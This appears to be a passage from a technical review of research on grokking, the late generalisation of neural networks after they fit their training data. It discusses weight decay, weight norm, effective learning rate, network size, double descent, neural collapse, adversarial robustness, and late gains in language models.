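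These results make it harder to interpret experiments that switch off weight decay to see whether the late gain disappears. If it does, weight decay may have been driving the change, or it may only have kept the logits small enough to stop rounding errors from eliminating the gradient. An experimenter using cross-entropy has to rule out such errors before concluding that weight decay drove the change.

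Prieto and colleagues then removed the scaling directly. At each step they subtracted the part of the gradient g that lies along the current weights w:

g − (w · g / w · w) w.

Without weight decay, networks trained this way generalised with no initial memorising phase. One reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps of plain gradient descent.

The classifier with two weights shows why this can help so much. At the starting weights (1, 3), the gradient pushes both weights up equally, in the direction (1, 1). The part of that push along the current weights is (0.4, 1.2), which leaves (0.6, −0.2). The classifier now raises w₁ and lowers w₂, so the weights turn towards equal values without growing. The training score can't exceed about 4.5, so the gradient never fades away. With a learning rate of 0.1, the times needed to correct the test points become:

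| Test point | Steps with the full gradient | Steps without the scaling part |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | about 1,750 | about 530 |
| (1, −0.9) | more than 10¹⁷ | about 3,900 |
| (1, −1) | never | never |

Growing logits fit the training data further without changing any answers, and they can hold back the updates that do change answers. Removing this growth doesn't determine what those updates change inside the model. In the classifier, they only shift the balance between two existing inputs, while in a network that learns modular addition, they may also build new features. The faster generalisation that Prieto and colleagues observed is therefore strong evidence about the cause of the delay, but not for a particular new mechanism.

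### Changing the size of the weights

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to the weight norm itself. They held the norm at a series of fixed values by rescaling the weights after every step, and trained the network as well as they could at each value. The training loss was high for small norms and close to zero above a certain size. The test loss was lowest near that size and rose again for larger norms. A network that starts with weights that are too large can therefore fit its training set quickly, but it generalises only after something has shrunk them. If weight decay of strength γ is the only force acting, shrinking the norm from w₀ to a suitable value w_c takes a time of

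ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ.

Experiments that changed the starting weights agreed with this. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another network of the same design. When they doubled its usual starting weights, it generalised late with weak weight decay, sooner with strong weight decay and not at all without it. When they halved the starting weights, it generalised quickly in every case. Larger starting weights also brought on late generalisation in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images. Holding the weights to a small norm almost removed the delay on an arithmetic task.

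*Grokking vs. Learning* also describes networks that switched between late and ordinary generalisation when only the size of the starting weights changed. For most random starts, the final test accuracies differed by at most a few percentage points, so the starting size mainly affected how long generalisation took. However, large starting weights also make training lazy, meaning that features take longer to change. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the delay comes from the weight norm or from the slower change in features.

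Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the same idea into a formula. The delay is proportional to

(1/γ) · log(V₁ / V₂),

where V₁ is the squared weight norm when the network has memorised its training set, V₂ is the squared norm after it has generalised, and γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks. They tested the formula in 293 runs, mostly on modular addition. The table gives part of their comparison of decay strengths on a 97-hour clock, with ten runs for each.

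| Decay strength | Runs that generalised | Average step | V₁ | V₂, or the value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | none | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5 | 0 | none | none | 232 |

The middle rows fit the formula fairly well. The networks in the first row were probably still on the way to generalising when training stopped, though Truong and colleagues take that row as evidence that grokking doesn't happen when weight decay is too weak. Those runs lasted only 15,000 steps, and the formula gives a delay of well over 100,000 steps if the shrinking rate they measured elsewhere is scaled down for the weaker decay. The squared norm had also fallen by 19%, about as much as expected at that rate.

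Other results fit the formula less well. With a decay strength of 1, the average time to generalise rose from 840 steps to about 100,000 as the learning rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001. That is about 120 times as long for a learning rate 20 times lower, so the formula can work only if the norms also changed a lot. The squared norm fell by 0.14% per step when the decay was 0.1%. Reducing every weight by 0.1% would by itself reduce the squared norm by about 0.2%, which suggests that the gradient was counteracting the decay in some of the weights. Truong and colleagues instead compare the 0.14% directly with the 0.1%, and suggest that AdamW shrinks the weights faster than weight decay alone would.

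They also prove that the norm has to fall for late generalisation to occur. The proof assumes that weight decay is present and that the test loss stays high as long as the norm is above its final value. The second assumption is close to the conclusion itself. The theorem also doesn't cover networks that generalise without weight decay while their norm rises, so it can't be a general account of late gains.

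### Is it the norm, or the size of the steps?

A fall in the weight norm could cause late generalisation or result from it. Liu and colleagues argue that the fall lets the network generalise, while Varma and colleagues argue that the norm can fall because the network is coming to rely on a more efficient mechanism.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that a step of a given size changes a network more when its weights are small. Late generalisation may therefore depend on the effective learning rate, which for optimisers such as Adam is roughly the learning rate divided by the weight norm. Weight decay raises this rate by shrinking the weights, but an experimenter can also raise it without reducing the norm.

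Researchers trained one-layer transformers for a million steps on 20% of the addition table for a 117-hour clock, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In half of the experiment, they regularly rescaled the weights to keep their norm roughly constant. Those networks generalised quickly and consistently when the learning rate was high enough. Without rescaling, networks needed strong weight decay to generalise as reliably. Generalisation therefore did not require the norm to fall.

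Lyle and colleagues brought on generalisation at a time they chose by temporarily raising the effective learning rate. They first trained networks at a learning rate too low for them to generalise, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps. Raising it to 0.01 then made the networks generalise, but raising it to 0.001 did not. The larger rise also clearly changed which hidden units were active on the training examples, so the features were changing when the networks generalised. Because the researchers chose when to raise the learning rate, this is better evidence of a cause than a measurement that happens to change before test accuracy does.

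Changing the features was not always enough to make a network generalise. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation to the transformer, the networks with a constant norm failed to generalise even at high learning rates. The new layers made the inputs to attention much larger, which made attention harder to train. The networks generalised once weight decay shrank the scaling factors in those layers, so the size of particular weights can affect generalisation even where the overall norm doesn't.

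This result suggests that some of the speed-up in the experiment by Prieto and colleagues may come from keeping the effective learning rate from falling. Removing the part of the gradient that scales the logits also stops the weights from growing, and growing weights lower the effective learning rate.

### Late generalisation without weight decay

Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division run. Liu and colleagues also used none in an experiment where a network learned to predict a property of molecules from 200 examples. With starting weights three times the usual size, the network's test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps. Liu and colleagues infer that something else in training must have acted like weight decay.

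In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak and Littwin (2022) proposed that instability in the optimiser may trigger late generalisation. Very late in training, optimisers such as Adam can alternate between stable and unstable periods, and the norm of the last layer's weights rises and falls with them. In their experiments without explicit regularisation, networks generalised late almost only when an unstable period began.

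The instabilities can't be the whole explanation either. Some networks generalise late with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, so an adaptive optimiser isn't always needed, and Varma and colleagues saw no such instabilities in most of their own experiments. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the unstable periods might help by keeping rounding errors from stopping training completely. Lyle and colleagues' proposal of a high effective learning rate would also fit, since the weights change by unusually large amounts during an unstable period. Preventing the instabilities while keeping everything else the same would test their role more directly than observing that they coincide with generalisation.

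Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their account. Late generalisation can happen without weight decay, which they think shows that the account is incomplete but not wrong. They suggest that another effect, such as gradient descent's tendency towards certain solutions, also favours generalising mechanisms, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two effects. This would explain why the delay grows as weight decay gets weaker but doesn't always become infinite.

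The reply is reasonable, but they did not measure the second effect, and an unspecified extra force could explain almost any delay. Their tests support the efficiency account for networks trained with weight decay. In networks trained without it, the known examples of late generalisation have several different causes, including training that slowly builds features as it continues to reduce the loss.

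### The size of the network

A network can memorise first and generalise later only if it is large enough to memorise its training set. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether this capacity is sufficient. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the modular division table for different primes, with ten runs at each size.

Networks trained on random labels could store about 0.785 bits per weight, which gives an estimate of their capacity to memorise. For a 113-hour clock, the training set has 6,328 equations. Storing a random choice among the network's 115 symbols for each equation takes about 43,000 bits, so a network needs roughly 55,000 weights to memorise the set. Yet networks well above this estimated size still generalised with no delay.

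Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how long a network takes to generalise on division, and how long it takes to memorise an equal number of random labels. Larger networks do both faster, but memorising speeds up more. Their fitted formulas give approximately these times for the 113-hour clock:

| Weights in the network | Epochs to generalise | Epochs to memorise random labels |
|---|---|---|
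| 138,000 | 190 | 1,450 |
| 276,000 | 90 | 65 |

The smaller network generalises before it could have memorised the data, so no delay appears. The larger one can memorise first.

Across ten clock sizes, the network size at which memorising and generalising took equally long closely tracked the size at which all ten runs began to show a delay, with a rank correlation of 0.988. However, the delay began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. One possible reason is that true answers are easier to fit than random ones, so the networks memorised them faster than the random-label runs suggested. The measured time to generalise may also include time spent memorising.

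When extended to larger clocks, the formulas predict that the range of network sizes with a consistent delay will narrow as the clock gets larger and vanish at about 168 hours. Song and Ye found five exceptions, on clocks with 173, 181 and 191 hours. On clocks with 193, 197 and 199 hours, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs.

Making memorisation harder can remove the delay before generalisation without changing the network's size much. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, representing each number by 14 random binary digits instead of giving it its own input. Training and test accuracy rose together, without weight decay. A network can therefore learn modular addition without memorising first.

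Depth is harder to study because deeper networks often need different training settings. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports that four-layer networks generalised in none of five runs, while two-layer networks usually succeeded. Eight-layer networks succeeded in three of five runs, but they were wider and had extra connections that make deep networks easier to train. In another of the paper's experiments, wider four-layer networks with weaker weight decay and a higher learning rate generalised in all five runs. The paper suggests that weight decay in the failed runs was too strong for the networks even to memorise their training data. The combination of settings therefore caused the failure, not the use of four layers.

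Larger networks don't always generalise more easily. Ootani's 360 runs used transformers with about 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights, and included the tests with missing rows. In those tests, no network of any size scored significantly above the ceiling set by its training data. Size also made little difference below the ceiling. With one row missing, the ceiling was 71%, and only two or three of the twelve networks of each size reached 70%.

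Ootani also made the task less consistent by letting some symbols stand for one number in the first position and another in the second. With five such symbols, seven of the twelve smallest networks generalised within 15,000 epochs, but only two of the middle-sized ones and none of the largest did. With lower learning rates or three times as much training, at most one of twelve large networks generalised. On the consistent task every network generalised, although the median time rose from 700 epochs for the smallest size to 2,300 for the largest. Song and Ye found the opposite trend, so the effect of size depends on the task and training settings.

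### Repeating a run

The earlier of Ootani's two studies found that floating-point arithmetic alone can decide whether a run generalises. Ootani trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on addition with a ten-hour clock. Each of 300 runs was done twice, first on one processor thread and then on four, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The number of threads only changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which slightly changes how it rounds them.

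That difference changed whether the network generalised in 49 of the 300 pairs, or 16%. One network's best test accuracy fell from 80% to zero, and another's rose from 25% to 100%. Because the changes went in both directions, the total number of successes rose only from 74 with one thread to 81 with four. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed 19 of 100 outcomes, but the totals were again almost the same (86 and 85).

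Ootani at first wrongly concluded from small numbers of runs that one task was beyond the network's ability, that the number of threads affected the success rate, and that graphics processors suppressed grokking. More runs or different settings corrected all three conclusions. The network had previously received some training on ordinary text, and it generalised only shortly after it memorised, so networks with very long delays may not show the same sensitivity.

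Long delays vary a great deal between runs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* compared five two-layer networks that differed only in their random seed. Three generalised 20,000 to 32,000 steps after fitting the training set, one took 210,000 steps, and one had not generalised when training ended at 400,000 steps.

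## Late generalisation in language models and image classifiers

Most of the networks described so far learned a small task from a few thousand examples. Researchers often chose the settings to produce a long delay, as with the enlarged starting weights in Liu and colleagues' digit classifier. Larger networks with ordinary settings also improve after fitting their training data, but usually by much less, and it is harder to find out what changed inside them.

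### Test error that falls twice

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 after replacing some of the training labels with wrong ones. In large networks, the test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting every training label, and then fell again. With 10% wrong labels, the final test error could be lower than the first minimum, in which case early stopping would have produced a worse network.

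They explain the pattern by the number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. This number grows with training time, and test error is highest when it is close to the size of the training set. They suggest that there is then effectively only one way to fit the data, and that fitting the wrong labels makes the network's answers to other examples worse. With more capacity, training can find a solution that fits the wrong labels with less harm to the other answers. They developed this argument for models of different sizes and regard the mechanism in deep networks as an open question.

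The second fall differs from grokking. The test error first began to fall early in training, long before the network had fitted its data. The wrong labels also seem to matter, because none of the runs Nakkiran and colleagues list without wrong labels showed a second fall during training. They also counted a training error of up to 10% as close to zero, so the network may still have been fitting its last training examples when its test error began to fall again.

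Their main runs had no weight decay, so the falling training loss is the most likely cause. A second fall in test error is not evidence of new features, because further fitting could be enough to produce it. Nakkiran and colleagues saw test error rise and fall with model size even in a network whose first layer kept its random starting weights, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows the same for a linear model. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites an exact solution for changes over training time in a model with fixed random features.

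Nakkiran and colleagues did not examine the networks' internals. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) comes closer by measuring how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in the image. In networks large enough to fit CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, this sensitivity also rose and then fell during training. The networks evidently became smoother, but their training loss followed the same pattern, so the measurements can't show whether the networks learned new features or made better use of old ones.

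### Training image classifiers past zero error

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how much image classifiers gain from further training after fitting correctly labelled data. They trained three standard designs on seven datasets, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. They counted training error as zero once training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because some of the datasets contain mislabelled images. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, from then to the end of training.

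| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL-10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

The median gain was 0.35 points, and three of the 21 networks got worse. Even these figures may overstate the improvement. For each combination, Papyan and colleagues tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the network with the best test error at the end of training, which favours runs that improved late. They also divided the learning rate by ten at two points during training, and some of the gain may come from those cuts.

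The last layer of features changed much more than the accuracy did. Papyan and colleagues call the change neural collapse, and it has four parts:

1. The features of training images in the same class converge on their average.
2. The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), which for ten classes means about 96 degrees.
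3. The readout weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose average is nearest.

Further fitting of the readout can't explain all of this, because it doesn't change the features. Scaling up the features can't explain it either, because Papyan and colleagues found that images of the same class moved closer together relative to the distance between classes, and scaling leaves that ratio unchanged. But they also proved that parts 3 and 4 follow from parts 1 and 2 if the readout reaches the maximum-margin solution, as it does under gradient descent on fixed features. Once the features have collapsed, further fitting of the readout is therefore enough to produce parts 3 and 4.

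It is much less clear that the collapse improved the test answers. A slow change in the readout could also produce gains of less than one point. Fitting a new readout to the features from when training error first reached zero would help settle this, but Papyan and colleagues compared only the networks' own answers. They also used weight decay throughout, so the falling loss and the decay could both have driven the change. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes settings in which more collapse on the training set is associated with worse test performance. Han and colleagues' experiments on photograph classifiers suggest the same.

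### Late resistance to altered images

A network's ordinary test accuracy can level off while its answers to harder inputs keep improving. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tested classifiers on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make a network answer wrongly. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on these images began to rise only after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps, it was almost as high as accuracy on the original images.

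To see what was changing, Humayun and colleagues measured local complexity. A network with ReLU units is linear within small regions of its input space, and the boundaries between regions are where a hidden unit switches on or off. Local complexity is roughly the number of these boundaries near an image. The researchers placed 50 points around the image at a small distance, passed them through the network, and counted the units that were on for some points and off for others.

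Local complexity usually fell, rose while the network fit its training data, and then fell again. During the second decline, which began before the late gain in resistance, the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered where the network's answer changes from one class to another. The measurement shows that the network's function was changing near the images, but it doesn't identify any new features.

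Weight decay is unlikely to be the general cause of the late gain, because most of these runs had none, and increasing it from 0 to 1 in a digit classifier delayed the gain. The gain came earlier with larger batches, larger networks and more data with correct labels, and later with more data with random labels. Humayun and colleagues say they don't know why the boundaries move so late.

Adding batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network at a standard scale, removed the gain or greatly delayed it, so the "always" in the paper's title is too strong. But batch normalisation may not always prevent resistance from improving late in training. Papyan and colleagues used it in their networks and found, with a different attack, that most of the improvement in resistance came after training error reached zero.

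Further fitting could also make a network look more resistant than it is. The attack that Humayun and colleagues used follows the gradient of the loss to find harmful changes. That gradient can vanish if the logits grow large enough, as it did in Prieto and colleagues' networks. The attack may then fail even though a small harmful change still exists.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the tests with AutoAttack, which combines several kinds of attack and is harder to defeat in this way. They still found that resistance to attack emerged late in training, both in image classifiers and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. It appeared alongside massive activations, which are a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest.

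They proved that, under certain conditions, such values keep a network's features away from the boundaries. Suppose a hidden unit switches on when 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ exceeds 0.5. The features (1, 0) are 0.1 away from the unit's boundary. If h₂ is 100 instead of 0, the distance is 80.1, so a small change to the image is very unlikely to switch the unit off.

To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest values in the Shakespeare model to zero. The share of its predictions that survived an attack fell from 59% to 2%, and local complexity rose from 12 to 43. Setting four random values to zero changed little. But zeroing the largest values also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%. Earlier work they cite found that replacing massive activations with their average does almost no harm. These values therefore seem to act as constants, and removing a constant the network relies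 on may damage it in many ways. The experiment also used the finished model, so it doesn't show that the growth of these values caused the late gain during training.

### From one grammatical rule to another

In transformers trained on structured language, the late gains can be as large as those in arithmetic. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained small transformers on data that either of two rules could explain. One task was to turn statements into questions. Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front turns "The dog is asleep" into "Is the dog asleep?" For "The dog that has eaten is asleep", only the main-clause rule works, because the other rule gives "Has the dog that eaten is asleep?"

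The training sentences fitted both rules, and the generalisation test used sentences for which only the main-clause rule works. Murty and colleagues trained ten networks at each of five depths, for 300,000 steps. At the best depth, the networks soon stopped improving on new sentences like those in the training set. Their average accuracy on the generalisation test was below 40% at that point, but nearly 90% by the end of training. On a second task, which required the right form of a verb, average accuracy rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. Earlier studies had concluded that ordinary transformers fail these tests, but those studies had stopped training too early.

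This delay began when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off, not when training error reached zero, a point Murty and colleagues did not report. They describe the change as a move from memorisation to generalisation. But the networks could already handle new sentences of the familiar kinds before the change, so they had probably learned a rule for these rather than only memorising answers.

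Murty and colleagues measured how closely a tree-shaped computation, which combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences, could approximate each network's computation. This score rose in every network during training and was highest in networks of the depth that generalised best. Very shallow and very deep networks rarely passed the generalisation test. The weight norm rose at every depth they examined, so a shrinking norm can't explain the late improvement in generalisation.

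The trees that best matched each network's computation also moved closer to correct English grammar, even in networks that never generalised. A network can therefore develop a structure that suits the task without giving the right answers. The researchers did not disrupt the tree-like computation to see whether the answers depended on it.

### Two-step reasoning over facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found a much longer delay, and they traced how the network produced its training answers while those answers stayed right. The network had to combine two facts. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it had to work out when Barack's wife was born without writing down the intermediate step.

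The researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, which makes 40,000 single facts, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all of them. They also generated two-step facts from 95% of the single facts and added some of these to the training set, about 7.2 for each single fact. The remaining 5% of single facts never appeared in a two-step combination during training.

The network's training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on unseen two-step questions was still at most 9.2%. Accuracy on these unseen questions approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. But the network had not learned to combine facts it had seen only on their own, never as part of a two-step question, even after 2 million steps.

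Wang and colleagues used causal tracing to find out which internal values the answers depended on. They ran the network on a training question and again on a slightly different question with another answer. Then they copied one internal value from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed. They did this at checkpoints throughout the delay.

In the finished network, the lower five layers look up the first fact and store the intermediate entity, Michelle. The upper three layers then look up the second fact, which is about Michelle. When the network had just fitted its training set, it already stored the intermediate entity in the fifth layer, but replacing that value rarely changed the answer. The effect of replacing it became much stronger during the delay. At first, the network probably linked each whole question directly to a memorised answer, and only later learned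 to use the intermediate entity.

This is strong evidence that the computation changed. The training answers stayed the same while the values they depended on changed, and scaling up the outputs wouldn't produce that pattern. The result also shows that the late change can be in how later layers use an existing feature. But Wang and colleagues did not prevent the second lookup from forming, which would have directly tested whether the late gain depended on it.

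They attribute the change to efficiency, as Varma and colleagues do for modular addition. For each single fact, a network that memorises everything must store 8.2 items on average, the fact itself and 7.2 two-step facts. A network that combines facts needs at most two copies of each single fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, as this account predicts. When the training set had 18 two-step facts for each single fact, accuracy on unseen questions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training set, so there was little or no delay.

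Increasing the number of entities while keeping this ratio fixed did not shorten the delay relative to the time needed to fit the training set. Wang and colleagues conclude that the delay depends on the make-up of the training set, not its size. This is compatible with Varma and colleagues' results, because extra examples from a fixed addition table add only to what the memorising mechanism must store, whereas extra entities add to what both mechanisms must store.

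Wang and colleagues also trained the network to compare two entities, for example to say which of two people is younger. It again generalised late, but this time it could also answer questions about facts it had seen only individually.

The difference comes from where the network stores its facts. When it compares two ages, its lower layers retrieve both at the same time and its upper layers compare them. New facts are also stored in the lower layers, so the comparison works on them too. In two-step questions, the second lookup happens in the upper layers, which hold copies only of facts used as a second step in training. The network could still find the intermediate entity for a new question, but its upper layers had no copy of the second fact.

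Wang and colleagues made layers share weights so that facts stored in the lower layers would also be available in the higher ones. The network then did better on two-step questions about new facts, which supports their explanation for the failure. The result also means that a network can generalise late to unseen questions without learning a method that works for every fact it knows.

### What counts as memorised during pretraining

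In pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. It usually sees each passage only once or a few times. Most points in a text have many reasonable continuations, so the model's training error never gets close to zero. Researchers who look for late generalisation in pretraining therefore have to define it for selected parts of the data.

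Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, did this for OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights, using ten checkpoints from its pretraining. They counted a passage as memorised once its average loss fell below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. They chose the thresholds so that 20 to 25% of passages would qualify before the end of training. In tests of different thresholds, they used values from 1.5 to 2.0. The typical probability of the correct token is 22% at a loss of 1.5 and 14% at a loss of 2.0, so these passages were far from zero error.

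A passage could also count as memorised before the model had trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the loss is low in such cases because the model combines what it learned from other text. In small experiments, doing this would count as generalisation.

The researchers grouped training passages by when their loss levelled off, and test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently. They matched the groups by similarity of meaning. In the matched groups they show for mathematics, test accuracy jumped some time after the training loss levelled off. But a jump was inevitable, because each test group contains only questions that the model began to answer consistently at the same checkpoint. The length of the delay also depends on which groups they matched.

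Internal changes are convenient to follow in OLMoE because each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each passage, Li and colleagues listed the most heavily used experts in every layer, then counted how many insertions, deletions and substitutions were needed to turn one passage's list into another's. After passages counted as memorised, this distance kept falling between passages in the same subject area, so the model was handling related passages in more similar ways. The distance fell most in the early layers but rose in the last layer. Distances between passages of mathematics and computer code showed no steady trend.

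The change in routing was measured inside the model, but its link to generalisation rests on correlation. Across checkpoints, the distance between lists had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with test accuracy. There were at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated. Li and colleagues did not alter the routing during OLMoE's training to see whether test accuracy changed. They also gave each checkpoint extra training to follow instructions before testing it, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the gains, as Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*.

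### Grammar learned from phrases

Muckatira and colleagues avoided this problem by testing language models directly on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. For each pair, they picked out the short phrase that contains the error and the words needed to recognise it, such as "this sketches" in the ungrammatical sentence and "this sketch" in the grammatical one. They counted a pair as exposed if either version of the phrase appeared in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

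Three models with 60 million weights each were trained for 2,000 steps and tested every 100 steps. The table shows the delay between the models reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching 80% on unexposed pairs.

| Type of grammar | Example | Delay in each run, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch, not this sketches | 500, 200, 100 |
| Subject and verb, changing the verb | Paula references, not Paula reference | 500, 300, 400 |
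| Subject and verb, changing the subject | students perform, not student perform | 300, 900, threshold not reached |
| Irregular past forms | the mushroom went bad, not gone bad | 500, 600, 500 |
| Sentences with "there" | there is soon to be, not there is willing to be | 500, 400, 400 |

Random splits of the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced delays this long, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The order was generally the same in models with 35 million and 130 million weights.

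The delay may still have causes other than exposure to the phrases. Phrases that appear in the training text probably contain more common words, which would make those pairs easier regardless of exposure, and random splits don't control for this. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared at any time during the 2,000 steps, even after the model had learned to get it right. Muckatira and colleagues selected these five types from 67 sets of sentence pairs, partly because they showed a delay. They left out a sixth set that had passed the earlier stages of selection because it showed no delay.

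Training error was far from zero. The training loss was still falling and ended at 4.00, or a typical probability of about 2% for the correct token. For most types, the models' preference for the grammatical sentence grew gradually, so part of the apparent jump comes from scoring each answer as only right or wrong. These results look more like ordinary learning, in which models learn familiar phrases first, than like a late gain after the models have fitted the data.

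Muckatira and colleagues also found changes inside the model. In the determiner example, the attention that one component directed from the noun to the determiner rose by about 0.8. The researchers also subtracted the model's features for each ungrammatical sentence from those for its grammatical partner. The effective rank of these differences rose after the delay, whereas the rank of the weight matrices fell in the small arithmetic networks. These results don't conflict, because they measure different quantities, but they show that falling rank isn't always a sign of generalisation. The researchers did not intervene on the attention components or the features, so they can't say whether these changes produced the better answers.

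Fahradyan and colleagues report one of the few ablations connected with a late change in pretraining. They followed checkpoints of Pythia, a language model with 160 million weights, and measured its resistance to small changes in the numbers that represent its input tokens. Resistance rose with the massive activations. In a trained model, only 6.6% of predictions survived an attack. Setting the six largest activations to zero reduced this to 1.0%, while removing six random ones reduced it only to 6.1%. But removing the largest activations also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 41% to 21%, so the ablation has the same weakness as the experiment on the Shakespeare model.
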